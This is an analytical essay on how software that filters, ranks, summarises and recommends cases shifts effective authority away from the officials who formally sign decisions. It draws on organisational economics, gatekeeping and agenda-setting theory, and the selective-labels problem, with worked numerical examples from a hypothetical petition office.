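# How automated filtering, ranking and recommendation shape decisions that humans formally make

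## Formal authority, effective authority and the stages before a decision

When an employer turns down a job applicant, an immigration officer refuses a visa or a court declines to hear a petition, someone with the recognised right to make that decision signs it. In large organisations, software now does much of the work that comes before the decision. It selects cases, drops some, ranks the rest, summarises the files and recommends an answer. A *mediating system* is software that does one or more of these things before a human decides. Such systems are now common. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 409 entries in the Canadian federal government's first register of artificial-intelligence systems. The entries include tools for summarising documents, scoring parcels for risk, routing cases and recommending an official's next step, and 86% of the systems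 served the government's internal work.

The person who signs may control the outcome fully, partly or hardly at all, and the signature looks the same each time.

### Two kinds of authority

The usual terms come from economics. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Formal authority rests on an office, a contract or a law. Real authority, called *effective authority* here, is actual control over which outcome results. Their examples involve people, not software. Shareholders have limited control over the board they formally command, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. An outside member of a thesis jury who first sees the thesis when it is finished can usually do little except accept it. In brief, they argue that a superior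 without the time to study a proposal does better to approve it than to guess at an alternative.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes an everyday hiring case in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its 2026 report on automated recruitment. A tool scores applicants' answers and shows the hiring manager a red, amber or green label for each person. The manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them.

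The recruiter has the same formal authority over every file, but her effective authority depends on the label. She weighs a green applicant's answers and could decide either way. With a red applicant, the label determines the result and she only records it, so control lies with the tool and whoever chose its weights (recruiters, according to the ICO). In the ICO's other example, a recruiter who could be using identical software reviews every applicant's score, profile, answers and CV before deciding.

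Nobody has measured well how common the red-label pattern is. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the summary of the same report, draws on conversations between March 2025 and January 2026 with more than 30 employers who volunteered, and the regulator notes that this was not an audit. It concludes that many employers are "likely" relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement.

The set-up of a decision process does not by itself show who influences the outcome. At the US Supreme Court, most justices have long shared a "cert pool", in which one law clerk summarises each petition for review and may recommend whether to grant it. Critics said that the clerks had taken over the Court's agenda. Palmer (2001), in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"*, checked the memos for cases that the Court took. Only 24% of those memos plainly recommended review in the 1972–1974 terms. In 1984–1985, 51% did, and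 another 24% recommended against it. Palmer points out that agreement would not have proved influence either, since clerks and justices may apply the same criteria. The study could not cover the petitions that the Court refused, where a filter would have its effect, because Justice Powell, whose papers supplied the memos, destroyed his records of them. Some justices have admitted that they do not look at every petition, according to ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In*.

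### From detection to decision

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A finer division helps in working out who controls an outcome, because a person loses different things at different points. This section uses six stages, in the order a case usually reaches them.

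*Detection* turns something in the world into a case. In one example from Das and colleagues, Canada's border agency scores low-value courier packages for risk. This stage passes on a flag, often with a score, and leaves out whatever did not match what the designers chose to measure. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) places the beginning of authority here, before anyone has decided anything, when need is converted into a predicted cost and merit into a score. If the measure misses someone's need, no file is created, so that person has no refusal to complain about.

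A *filter* stops some existing cases from reaching the human decision-maker. Because the official doesn't see these cases, she normally can't tell how well the filter selected them. Filters can approve people as well as exclude them. Under the rules for ETIAS, the European Union's travel-authorisation system for visitors who need no visa, an application that produces no "hit" against databases and risk profiles is authorised automatically, while one that produces a hit goes to a national office for manual processing. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, uses ETIAS as an example of a system in which officials never see the automatic approvals.

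*Ranking* sets the order in which cases reach an official, or the queue they join. Every file stays in the system and the official may open any of them, but low-ranked cases wait longer and get less attention. In the UK's settlement scheme for European residents, software sent more complex applications to more senior caseworkers. Another British tool, used from 2015 to 2020, sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave the riskier streams more scrutiny. The Home Office said in its defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may be accurate, but it leaves out how the allocation could have affected officers' decisions. Palmiotto reports that applications from certain nationalities took longer and were refused more often, though this alone doesn't show how much was due to the stream and how much to differences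 among the applications.

A *summary* gives the official a short account in place of the full file. Omitted details are harder to notice than a missing case, since she would have to open the file to find them. One such tool, in Canada, highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' requests to hire foreign workers. Das and colleagues argue that summarising tools shift an official's discretion from interpreting a case to verifying someone else's interpretation.

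A *recommendation* is a proposed outcome, score or label that the human sees before deciding. It can come without reasons or any indication of how uncertain it is. Many entries in the Canadian register don't mention uncertainty. Das and colleagues write that authority "formally remains" with the official, but that these tools can narrow the official's discretion, particularly where performance targets favour the same outcome. They studied register entries and did not observe officials at work, so this is a plausible mechanism whose strength they did not measure.

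The last stage is the *decision*, the act that takes legal or organisational effect. Which step counts as the decision is itself debatable. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of profiling in several stages, warns that automation early in a process can rule out outcomes even when humans have real input later, and that attention to the final step may distract from the earlier ones. Real products also combine the stages. The red label in the hiring case is a recommendation, but it also works as a ranking because the manager reads greens first, and as a filter for applicants whose answers she never opens.

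### Two directions of access

An organisation can widen an official's access to cases without changing affected people's access to the official, and vice versa. The hiring manager had access to every applicant's answers, but a rejected applicant had no evident way of getting her to read them.

European data-protection law deals mostly with the applicant's side of this process. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and it calls for safeguards where it allows exceptions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that these safeguards may include a right to obtain human intervention. This right lets applicants reach an official, but it doesn't help the official see people who never ask. *Escalation* is the passing of a case to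 a human, either because a person requests it or because a system triggers it.

### Recall, precision, threshold and reading capacity

The later comparisons use four quantities. *Recall* is the share of deserving cases that a filter lets through. *Precision* is the share of the cases let through that are deserving. A *threshold* is the minimum score a case needs to pass. Lowering it cannot reduce recall, since every case that passed before still passes, but it usually reduces precision because weaker cases also pass. *Reading capacity* is the number of cases the human can properly examine in a given period.

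Capacity and threshold are often the same choice seen from two sides. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, model an agency that wants to find the neediest share β of a population and can screen only a share α. It predicts each person's welfare f(x) from the available data and screens everyone below a cutoff t(α), which it sets so that exactly the affordable share falls below it. The cutoff then reflects the staffing budget, and nobody need have judged that a person just above it is well enough off. They measure the value of the arrangement as

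V = Pr[ f(x) ≤ t(α) | Y ≤ t(β) ],

where Y is the person's true welfare. In words, V is the probability that someone who really is among the worst-off gets screened, or recall under a limit on capacity. A false alarm does no harm in itself on this measure, but it does use up a place.

### The petition office

Colombia's Constitutional Court uses software called PretorIA to help it choose which *tutela* cases (actions to protect constitutional rights) to review. Derechos Digitales' *AI and Inclusion* describes how the software labels lower-court rulings by categories that the Court's staff defined. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) puts the volume at about 4,500 cases a day.

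A hypothetical office receives 1,000 petitions a week, of which 100 deserve action. Its one officer can read 50, and any petition left unread fails. A filter passes 200 petitions, 80 of them deserving. A ranking then selects 50 of those 200 for the officer to read, and 40 of these are deserving.

| | Petitions | Deserving | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received in the week | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
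| After the filter | 200 | 80 | 40% | 80% |
| Before the officer, after the ranking | 50 | 40 | 80% | 40% |
| For comparison, 50 drawn at random | 50 | about 5 | about 10% | about 5% |

The officer grants 90% of the deserving petitions she reads, so 36 succeed. Without the software, she would read 50 petitions at random, about 5 of them deserving, and grant 4 or 5 of those. With the software, about eight times as many deserving petitioners get what they need, and any objection to the arrangement has to be weighed against that benefit.

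The same software settles most outcomes before she opens a file. Of the 1,000 petitions, 950 fail unread, including 60 of the 64 deserving petitions that fail. An officer who can read only 50 would leave 950 unread however the 50 were chosen, but the software determines which ones. A random draw would give every petitioner a one in twenty chance of being read, and nobody would control who was chosen. The filter and the ranking select petitions by a criterion instead, so whoever sets that criterion gains an effective authority that nobody would have under a random draw.

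Better software could not find every deserving petition either. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that when an agency can screen only a share α of people, and a larger share β are in need, even perfect prediction finds only α/β of those in need. Here the officer can read 5% of the petitions and 10% are deserving, so perfect software would bring the officer half of the deserving ones, or 50 instead of the current 40. To find more than 50, the officer would have to read more petitions.

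Their wider result also favours expanding screening capacity across a broad middle range of predictive accuracy. In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes and errors, a small increase in the share of people screened finds at least as many additional worst-off people as an equal increase in the share of variation explained. This holds when predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency can screen no more people than are in need. They found the same pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Whether an office should hire readers or improve its software still depends on the cost of each, which they deliberately leave to be added separately.

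### Three arrangements

The petition office could attach its human to the process in three ways.

Under *human sign-off*, no outcome takes effect until a person approves it. If the officer signs a sheet that closes all 950 unread petitions, sign-off is formally complete. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), however, treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. The officer may have permission to do all of this but lack the time. If the 950 petitions instead lapse without a signature, the office has sign-off for its grants but not for its refusals.

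Under *human review on request*, the software's outcome stands unless the affected person asks an official to look again. The petitioner now has to learn of the refusal and decide it is worth contesting. How many files the officer can read matters as much as before, since 950 people could ask for a review and she can read 50 files a week.

In a *direct machine decision*, the output takes effect without prior human approval. ETIAS is to issue authorisations by machine and leave refusals to people. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate likewise automates only positive answers in family-immigration and citizenship cases. Recruiters, by contrast, tend to automate refusals. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

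## Theories of gatekeeping, agenda control and delegated authority

Long before software filtered, ranked or recommended anything, social scientists were studying people who shape decisions without the authority to make them. They wrote about editors, courtiers and subordinates, so each theory needs some checking before anyone applies it to a machine.

### Gatekeepers

The psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the term "gatekeeper" in the 1940s, in work on how food reaches the family table. Food moves through channels such as the shop or the garden, and at certain points someone decides whether it goes further. Lewin thought news travels in much the same way. According to White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted 1964), Lewin held that either impartial rules or gatekeepers govern these points, and that a gatekeeper is "in power" over what gets in and what stays out, so a researcher first had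 to find out who the actual gatekeepers were.

White studied one of them, a newspaper editor he called Mr. Gates, who chose the national and international stories for a morning paper in the American Midwest with a circulation of about 30,000. For a week in February 1949, Mr. Gates put every story he rejected into a box. When he finished work at one in the morning, he wrote on each story why he had rejected it. Few studies of selection have such a record, and Palmer had no comparable record for the petitions the US Supreme Court refused.

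About 12,000 column inches of agency copy arrived that week, and Mr. Gates used 1,297, about a tenth. He printed about 31% of the science copy and 26% of the farm news, but only 8% of the crime stories and 7% of the human-interest material. Some of his notes were openly personal, such as "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides". When three agencies each sent him a cardinal's complaint about press coverage of a trial, he rejected all three versions.

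White concluded that the selection of news is "highly subjective", but his own count supports this only in part. In 423 of the notes, Mr. Gates dismissed a story as not worth reporting, but in 640 he gave some version of "no space". Those notes became more common as the evening went on, and a story that could have made the front page at half past seven might have had no chance at eleven. Much of the selection therefore came from limited space and the order of arrival, as it does in an office that can read only 50 petitions a week. The "no space" notes may also reflect his preferences, since he had chosen the stories that filled the page. The study also covers only one editor, who explained his choices hours after making them.

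White called the last editor in the chain the most important gatekeeper in many respects, because his rejection undoes the work of everyone before him, though he can't print a story that no reporter filed. White also describes later research by Walter Gieber, who studied 16 Wisconsin editors in the same job and found that they were "passive" and did not critically examine what the news agencies sent. If that is right, the agencies had most of the control in those newsrooms, and a researcher who watched only the editors would have missed it.

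*Algorithmic Gatekeeping for Professional Communicators* (Van Dalen, 2023) extends the idea of gatekeeping to automated procedures that select, edit, schedule or otherwise handle information as it becomes news. The definition covers both software inside news organisations and social media feeds.

### Issues that never come to a vote

Political scientists had a related argument about who holds power in a community. In the 1950s and early 1960s, Robert Dahl and other "pluralists" answered the question by studying important decisions and recording whose preferences won. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method can only detect power over issues that someone has raised. They thought power has a second face, which they called nondecision-making, where actual decisions are limited to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions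 and procedures.

The 1962 article *Two Faces of Power* gives the example of a professor who is unhappy with a long-standing policy at his university and resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting. When the moment comes, he says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to lose. The minutes record no dispute, so a researcher who reads them will find no evidence that anyone exercised power over him.

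This argument fits filters well, since a study of an official's rulings shows nothing about the complaints that software kept from her. It also creates a problem of evidence, because a researcher has to show that something would have come up without the barrier. White could do this because Mr. Gates saved the wire stories he rejected.

*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate nondecisions that result from covert control from those that result from a general bias in how institutions work. With software, the difference matters for blame. A manager might deliberately set a filter to give complaints about his own department low scores. Or the filter might use categories that someone drew up years ago, with no place for a new kind of complaint. The complainant hears nothing either way, but only in the first case did anyone intend that.

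Steven Lukes (1974), in *Power: A Radical View*, replied that Bachrach and Baratz had not gone far enough, because they still looked for a grievance, even one that never reached the agenda, and treated the absence of any grievance as agreement. Lukes argued that power can also shape what people want, so that no grievance forms. This third dimension of power is the hardest to demonstrate because it requires a claim about people's real interests. Lukes tied those interests to what people would choose if they were relatively free of the other party's power, but a researcher can easily end up deciding for them what they ought to want. An organisation that uses filters can partly test for this kind of power by telling people how it handled their files and seeing whether they then object.

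### Access to the person who decides

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, approached the question from the ruler's side. In a dialogue with a young man, Schmitt (1954), in *Gespräch über die Macht und den Zugang zum Machthaber* ("conversation on power and access to the holder of power"), starts from the limits of a single human mind. Even an absolute monarch depends on reports and advisers, and from the mass of true and false information around him he can take in only a few drops. Anyone who supplies those drops already has a share of his power. It makes no difference whether the supplier is a minister or a valet, as long as he gives impressions and motives to the person who will decide. (March and Simon made a comparable point about organisations in 1958.)

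Schmitt calls the space around a ruler an antechamber, with a corridor leading to the ruler's ear. Rulers who resent their advisers try to get around them, but in his examples they only become dependent on someone else. Frederick the Great grew so distrustful that he spoke openly only with his valet, who became influential as a result. The caliph Harun al-Rashid went out at night in disguise to hear the truth in the taverns of Baghdad, and Schmitt says he does not know what the caliph learned from such a doubtful source. Schmitt thinks good institutions can and should prevent some abuses, but that no organisation gets rid of the antechamber altogether.

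Schmitt's best historical case is Bismarck's resignation as German chancellor in 1890. Bismarck and the young Kaiser Wilhelm II disagreed about many policies, but Schmitt finds the core of the resignation letter in a dispute about procedure. Bismarck insisted on receiving whomever he liked and denied that the Kaiser could hear a report from any minister without him present. Both men understood that control over who reports to the ruler was worth fighting for. *In the Antechamber of Power* (2023) traces the same theme back to Schiller's play *Don Carlos*, Schmitt's other main example, in which a nobleman wins direct access to the king of Spain and is shot for it.

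Schmitt adds that as power concentrates in one person, the corridor cuts him and most of his subjects off from each other. The hiring manager who reads the green files is in a similar position, except that she could open the red ones. Unlike the caliph, an official today can also have someone draw rejected files at random, so that no adviser chooses what she sees. Schmitt's claim that every way around the antechamber leads to a new dependence is too strong for that case, although she still needs time to read the files.

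### What a veto is worth

Schmitt could not say how much an adviser gains from his position. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked this out for a simple case in which one party, the setter, makes a single proposal and another, the chooser, can accept or reject it but not change it. They were thinking of a public agency that asks voters to approve a budget, where spending reverts to a fixed level if the voters refuse.

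Suppose that the options lie on a line. The status quo is 2, the chooser's ideal is 5 and the setter's ideal is 10. The chooser wants to be as close to 5 as possible. The status quo is 3 away, so she will accept anything between 2 and 8. The setter wants the highest number she will accept, and proposes 8. (At exactly 8 she is indifferent. If she would refuse, the setter offers slightly less.)

The result has moved from 2 to 8, leaving the chooser as far from her ideal as when she started. Her full veto lets her block anything worse than the status quo, but it has not made her better off. If she could write the proposal herself, she would get 5.

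More generally, for a status quo q below the chooser's ideal c, and a setter whose ideal s lies above it, the setter proposes

x = min(s, 2c − q).

A status quo that is bad for the chooser therefore helps the setter. If q were 4 in this example, he could get only 6, but if it were 0 he could get the full 10. An official with a backlog is in a similar position to the chooser when software gives her one proposed outcome. If she rejects it, she has to work out the case herself, and the more work that takes, the further the proposal can be from what she would have chosen and still be accepted. The comparison is imperfect because Romer and Rosenthal's setter knows what the chooser will accept and proposes the outcome he likes best among those, while a recommendation system may only be designed to predict the right answer.

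A person who controls the order of votes can also influence a group's decision, even when every option is considered. Suppose one voter prefers A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. If they vote on A against B first, A wins, and then C beats A. If they start with B against C, B wins, and then A beats B. The winner depends on which pair came first, even though the same people vote with the same preferences. But if one option beats each of the others in a one-on-one vote, it wins in any such order, provided that people vote sincerely.

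Charles Plott and Michael Levine tested with real groups whether an agenda can influence a decision. They first tried it in Levine's flying club, which was about to vote on what aircraft to buy. Plott and Levine designed the agenda, and the club chose the fleet the two men wanted. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes a laboratory experiment in which they controlled committee members' preferences by paying them according to which option the committee chose. The agenda divided the options into sets, and the members voted between the sets. Groups with the same preferences made different choices under different agendas. The experiment shows that an agenda can change a result, but Plott and Levine knew the members' preferences precisely because they had created them, and someone who arranges an ordinary meeting usually knows much less.

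### How often the subordinate decides

Aghion and Tirole asked how often a subordinate gets his way when his superior keeps formal authority and can overrule him at any time. In their model, a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among at least three projects that look identical at first. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as an easier job or better career prospects. Some projects would seriously harm the principal or the agent, so neither wants to choose blindly.

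1. Both parties investigate. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns the same with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort.
2. The agent tells the principal about whichever projects he likes.
3. The principal picks a project, or none.

If the principal has learned the payoffs, she takes her own favourite and doesn't need the agent. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because in this model his favourite is on average better for her than doing nothing. The agent therefore has effective authority with probability (1 − E)e. With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the three possibilities are:

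| Who knows the payoffs | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, with or without the agent | E = 0.20 | The principal's favourite project |
| Only the agent | (1 − E)e = 0.72 | The agent's favourite, which the principal approves |
| Neither | (1 − E)(1 − e) = 0.08 | No project |

The principal signs every decision, and in 72% of cases the agent has determined what she signs. How much this costs her depends on how well their interests match. Aghion and Tirole write B for the profit from her favourite project and αB for what she can expect from the agent's favourite, so that α measures agreement. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected profit is

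EB + (1 − E)eαB.

With the same E and e, this comes to about 85% of B when α is 0.9 and about 42% when α is 0.3. The agent controls the same share of outcomes in both cases.

Overload enters through the principal's effort. She gains from learning the payoffs because she then gets B for certain, whereas without them she gets αB, and only if the agent is informed. If she supervises m identical agents, the cost of her attention depends on the total, mE. She keeps investigating until the gain from a little more attention equals its cost:

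(1 − αe)B = g′(mE),

where g′ is the cost of the last unit of attention. If the agents' behaviour stays the same, the left side doesn't change, so mE doesn't change either, and each agent gets a smaller share of a fixed amount. A principal who would reach E = 0.8 with one agent reaches only 0.2 with four. With e at 0.9, each agent's effective authority then rises from 0.18 to 0.72. No one has changed the principal's rights. The agents will also respond, since a proposal that the principal is unlikely to overrule is more worth preparing. That raises e, which gives her still less reason to investigate.

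In practice a principal may not spread her attention evenly. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that their model also has solutions in which she gives all of it to some subordinates and none to the rest. They set these solutions aside, but the uneven split looks more like the case of the hiring manager with her coloured labels than the even one does. In another variant of the model, urgency has a similar effect to overload, and a principal with a short deadline makes only a cursory check before approving.

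A principal who knows nothing about a case still has some power. Another footnote describes a case in which one possible project would lose her money. If the agent can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal isn't the losing one. An official without time to study a file could likewise insist on seeing the evidence on one critical point. This protects her from the worst outcomes but doesn't let her choose among the rest.

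The model contains no data, and the paper acknowledges that effective authority is hard to measure. It suggests counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warns that this can mislead because subordinates avoid making proposals they expect to be rejected. It also suggests finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek, a measure consistent with Schmitt's account of courtiers.

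### When the subordinate is software

Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm can benefit from an overloaded boss. A superior who is too busy to interfere gives her subordinates a reason to take initiative, and in the model a firm does best with somewhat more subordinates than its boss can properly supervise. This advantage mostly disappears when software makes the proposals, because software does not work harder when its proposals are accepted, though the effort of the people around it can still change.

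*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) alters the model to study this. An AI system and a human employee both look for a good project, and the organisation gives one of them the final say. E is now the AI's reliability, the probability that it finds the organisation's favourite project. The employee finds his own favourite with probability e, which depends on his effort. If whoever has the final say finds nothing, the other's proposal goes through.

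The employee puts in less effort as the AI improves, because his own search matters less often. They describe the danger as people who "fall asleep at the wheel". He tries harder if he has the final say, because the AI can't then displace a project he has found. With the simple effort cost they use as an illustration, he finds a project with probability 1 − E when the AI has the final say and 1 − βE when he has it, where β is the share of his own best benefit that he gets from the AI's choice. The table shows the organisation's payoff as a share of B, calculated from their equations with α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

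| Reliability of the AI (E) | Employee's success, AI has final say | Payoff | Employee's success, employee has final say | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

An AI that finds the right project 40% of the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI, even if the system is free and regardless of who has the final say, because the employee cuts back by more than the AI contributes. When the employee has the final say, the AI has to find the right project 80% of the time before it makes up for the effort it displaces. A perfect AI is better than any of these combinations, so the problem affects systems of middling quality.

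Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable AI than it could have, so that the employee keeps putting effort into the decision. If the employee has the final say, the organisation may even bias the AI towards proposals he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them. They call this "antagonistic AI". Both results hold only if the employee's effort depends strongly on the AI's quality. Where it doesn't, the organisation does better with a better AI. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how strong this effect is. It also counts only the organisation's payoff, which leaves out the loss to, for example, an applicant who is denied a job because of a deliberately biased proposal.

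*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a more recent working paper from the business school INSEAD, models two-tier services in which a gatekeeper decides which customers need a specialist. It divides information about a case's complexity into hard information, which people and algorithms can both observe, and soft information, which only the person dealing with the customer can pick up. Because the organisation can't verify soft information, a human gatekeeper can use it well or use it as cover for referring too many or too few customers, while an algorithm can't do either.

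Let a be the human gatekeeper's bias and v the variance of the soft information. When there is little soft information, routing by algorithm performs better if

|a| > √v.

The left side is how far the gatekeeper's own incentives skew their referrals, and the right side is the typical size of what the algorithm misses. If v is 0.04, that size is 0.2, so the algorithm should replace a gatekeeper with a bias of 0.3 but not one with a bias of 0.1. With more soft information, the right side needs a correction for how many cases lie near the borderline. More soft information can increase the algorithm's errors while reducing the harm from human bias, which may help explain why people still do this work where cases are very uncertain.

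The model also includes a compromise in which an algorithm screens cases before the human gatekeeper sees them. This reduces the number of people who need a specialist and don't get one, but not the number of unnecessary referrals. Under the rule, comparing accuracy on recorded data isn't enough to decide who should do the routing, because such data contain only the hard information. An organisation applying the rule would have to estimate a and v, but soft information is by definition hard to record.

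### Whether software can hold power

All these theories came from cases in which the intermediary wants something. Mr. Gates disliked suicide stories, Bismarck wanted to keep his office, and Romer and Rosenthal's setter wants 10. A filter has no personal or political motives. One could therefore argue that it is an impartial rule, Lewin's other category, and that talk of its power is figurative.

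The objection is partly right. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, the agent's effective authority is (1 − E)e, which depends on who knows enough to choose and not on what the agent wants. The agent's interests enter through α, which determines how much the principal loses. A recommendation system can therefore greatly influence the outcome without wanting any particular one. That is enough for effective authority in the sense used here, but power in Lewin and Schmitt's sense also requires someone who can use the influence for a purpose.

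The usual reply is that the purpose comes from whoever configures the system. Someone may choose a rule knowing whom it will favour, even if the rule is then applied impartially. In the agenda-setter model, the chooser faces the same choice whether a person proposes 8 or a program proposes 8 because a person set its target at 10. Athey and colleagues note that to give an AI the "correct" objective, an organisation has to define its aims and put them in digital form. Whoever does that work makes choices that the official who signs the decision may never see. How far vendors and managers exploit this position is a separate, empirical question.

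Van Dalen argues that the power of algorithms on social media comes from the interaction of platforms, audiences and professional communicators, rather than from the algorithms alone or only from the people who build them. This makes it difficult to isolate the algorithm's own contribution. He also distinguishes algorithms that follow fixed steps from those that keep adapting as they learn. Someone who writes a fixed rule can usually tell which cases it will exclude, whereas someone who trains a model chooses its objective and data and may not know that it has learned to exclude a particular group.

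In that last case, the person who configured the system could have set it up differently but did not choose this result, and neither did anyone else. This is the second kind of nondecision that *Nondecisions and Power* distinguishes, a bias without covert control. The official has lost effective authority over the excluded cases, and no one else has knowingly gained it. But once someone notices the pattern and can change it, leaving it in place becomes a choice, and that person then holds power over those cases.

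## Filtering and the cases no human sees

A filter that excludes the wrong cases is hard to correct because the mistake is hard to notice. Organisations learn mostly from the cases they handle, and a filter removes cases before anyone handles them.

### Scores, thresholds and the limit on recall

Many filters use a classifier, a program that gives each case a score and passes the cases that reach a threshold. The score is often an estimate of how likely the case is to belong to some category. The petition office's filter passed 200 petitions, including 80 of the 100 deserving ones. With the same scores, a stricter threshold might pass 100 petitions, 60 of them deserving, and a looser one might pass 400, 95 of them deserving.

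The filter's recall limits everything that happens afterwards. Write F for that recall, K for the share of the surviving deserving petitions that the ranking puts before the officer, and h for the share of those that she grants. The share of all deserving petitions that succeed is then

F × K × h = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

None of these numbers can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed F. An officer who never misjudged a file would raise the number of successes from 36 to 40. If the office also hired enough equally good readers for all 200 petitions that pass the filter, the number would reach its maximum of 80. Better training, more staff or a right to override the software wouldn't help the other 20 deserving petitioners, because the officer never sees their files.

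Several filters in sequence reject more deserving cases than any one of them would alone. If a case must pass three filters, each with 90% recall and independent errors, only 73% of the deserving cases get through.

### Errors that harm different people

The petition filter selects people for a benefit, so its errors harm those it wrongly leaves out, whereas detectors that select people for scrutiny, such as a tax audit or a fraud investigation, harm those they wrongly flag.

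| | Filter for a benefit (petitions) | Detector for scrutiny (suspected sham marriages) |
|---|---|---|
| The software wrongly selects a case | An official spends time on a weak petition | A genuine couple faces an investigation |
| The software wrongly leaves a case out | A deserving petitioner fails unread | A sham marriage goes ahead |
| The organisation learns the outcome for | Petitions that an official read | Couples that officials investigated |

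The recall limit applies to both, since an investigator can't uncover a sham marriage that she never looks at. But a rule requiring human review of only the selected cases protects different people in the two settings. If officials review every flagged couple before they investigate, they can drop the mistaken flags, and the people most at risk from an error get a second look. If an officer reviews every petition that passed the filter, the petitioners who were already ahead get a second look, while those the filter wrongly excluded get none.

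### Outcomes that nobody records

In 2017 the computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors formally described this gap in the records as the "selective labels" problem. A label is a recorded outcome used to train or test a predictive program, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and co-authors showed that outcomes produced by existing human decisions can severely limit what anyone can learn about alternative decisions. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, the results can misrepresent how accurate a diagnosis is for everyone else.

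*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z × Y*.

For the petition office, Y* is 1 if a petition deserves action and 0 if it doesn't. Z is 1 if someone reads the petition and 0 otherwise. Y is what the office records, and it is 0 for every unread petition, even one that deserves action.

The office can therefore measure precision but not recall from the files its officer reads, which gives a manager a misleading incentive to tighten the filter. If he lets 100 petitions pass instead of 200, precision at that stage rises from 40% to 60%, and a sample of the petitions that passed would show the improvement. Recall falls from 80% to 60%, but no record shows the drop. Also, if the office trains the next version of the software on past files, a type of petition that the filter never passes contributes no successes to learn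 from.

Lenders and researchers have tried to fill in the missing outcomes. One technique, reject inference, uses a model's predictions in place of the unknown outcomes of refused applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses a version of it, but points out that a model's average error over the whole population can't be determined from selective labels without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that refused applicants turn out like accepted ones with the same recorded data. That assumption fails if a loan officer refused people because of something she saw and didn't write down.

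De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. One reason is that the corrections give more weight to accepted cases that resemble the refused ones, but a fixed threshold accepts no cases with scores like theirs. De-Arteaga and her co-authors propose using experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome for types of cases on which experts reliably agree. The weakness of this approach is that experts can agree and all be wrong. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops the idea for child-maltreatment hotlines, where the authorities learn outcomes only for reports that a worker chose to follow up. In simulations, the approach did best in every setting except the one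 the paper describes as its failure mode.

Differences between officials are another source of evidence. If an office assigns cases at random and some officials are more lenient than others, the lenient officials' files show what happened to people whom the strict ones would have refused. If software screens the cases instead and applies one threshold to everybody, the office loses this variation, and with it a way of finding out what it misses.

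Without such evidence, recall should be estimated as a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives such ranges for cases where unrecorded factors may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. The petition office could calculate a cruder one. Suppose it knows that 80 of the 200 petitions that passed the filter are deserving, and knows nothing about the 800 that did not pass. If m of those 800 are deserving, recall is 80/(80 + m). Since m could be anything from 0 to 800, recall could be anything from 9% to 100%. If the office assumes that a rejected petition is no more likely to be deserving than one that passed, m is at most 320 and recall is at least 20%, but a range of 20% to 100% is still too wide to establish whether the filter works.

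### Reading rejected petitions at random

The office can narrow the range by reading some of the rejected petitions, chosen at random. In the example, 20 of the 800 are deserving, or 2.5%. The chance that n randomly drawn petitions include at least one of them is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.025)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, n has to be about 120. (The exact figure is 110, because the officer would not draw the same petition twice.) She can read 50 files a week, so searching for a single mistake would take all her time for more than two weeks.

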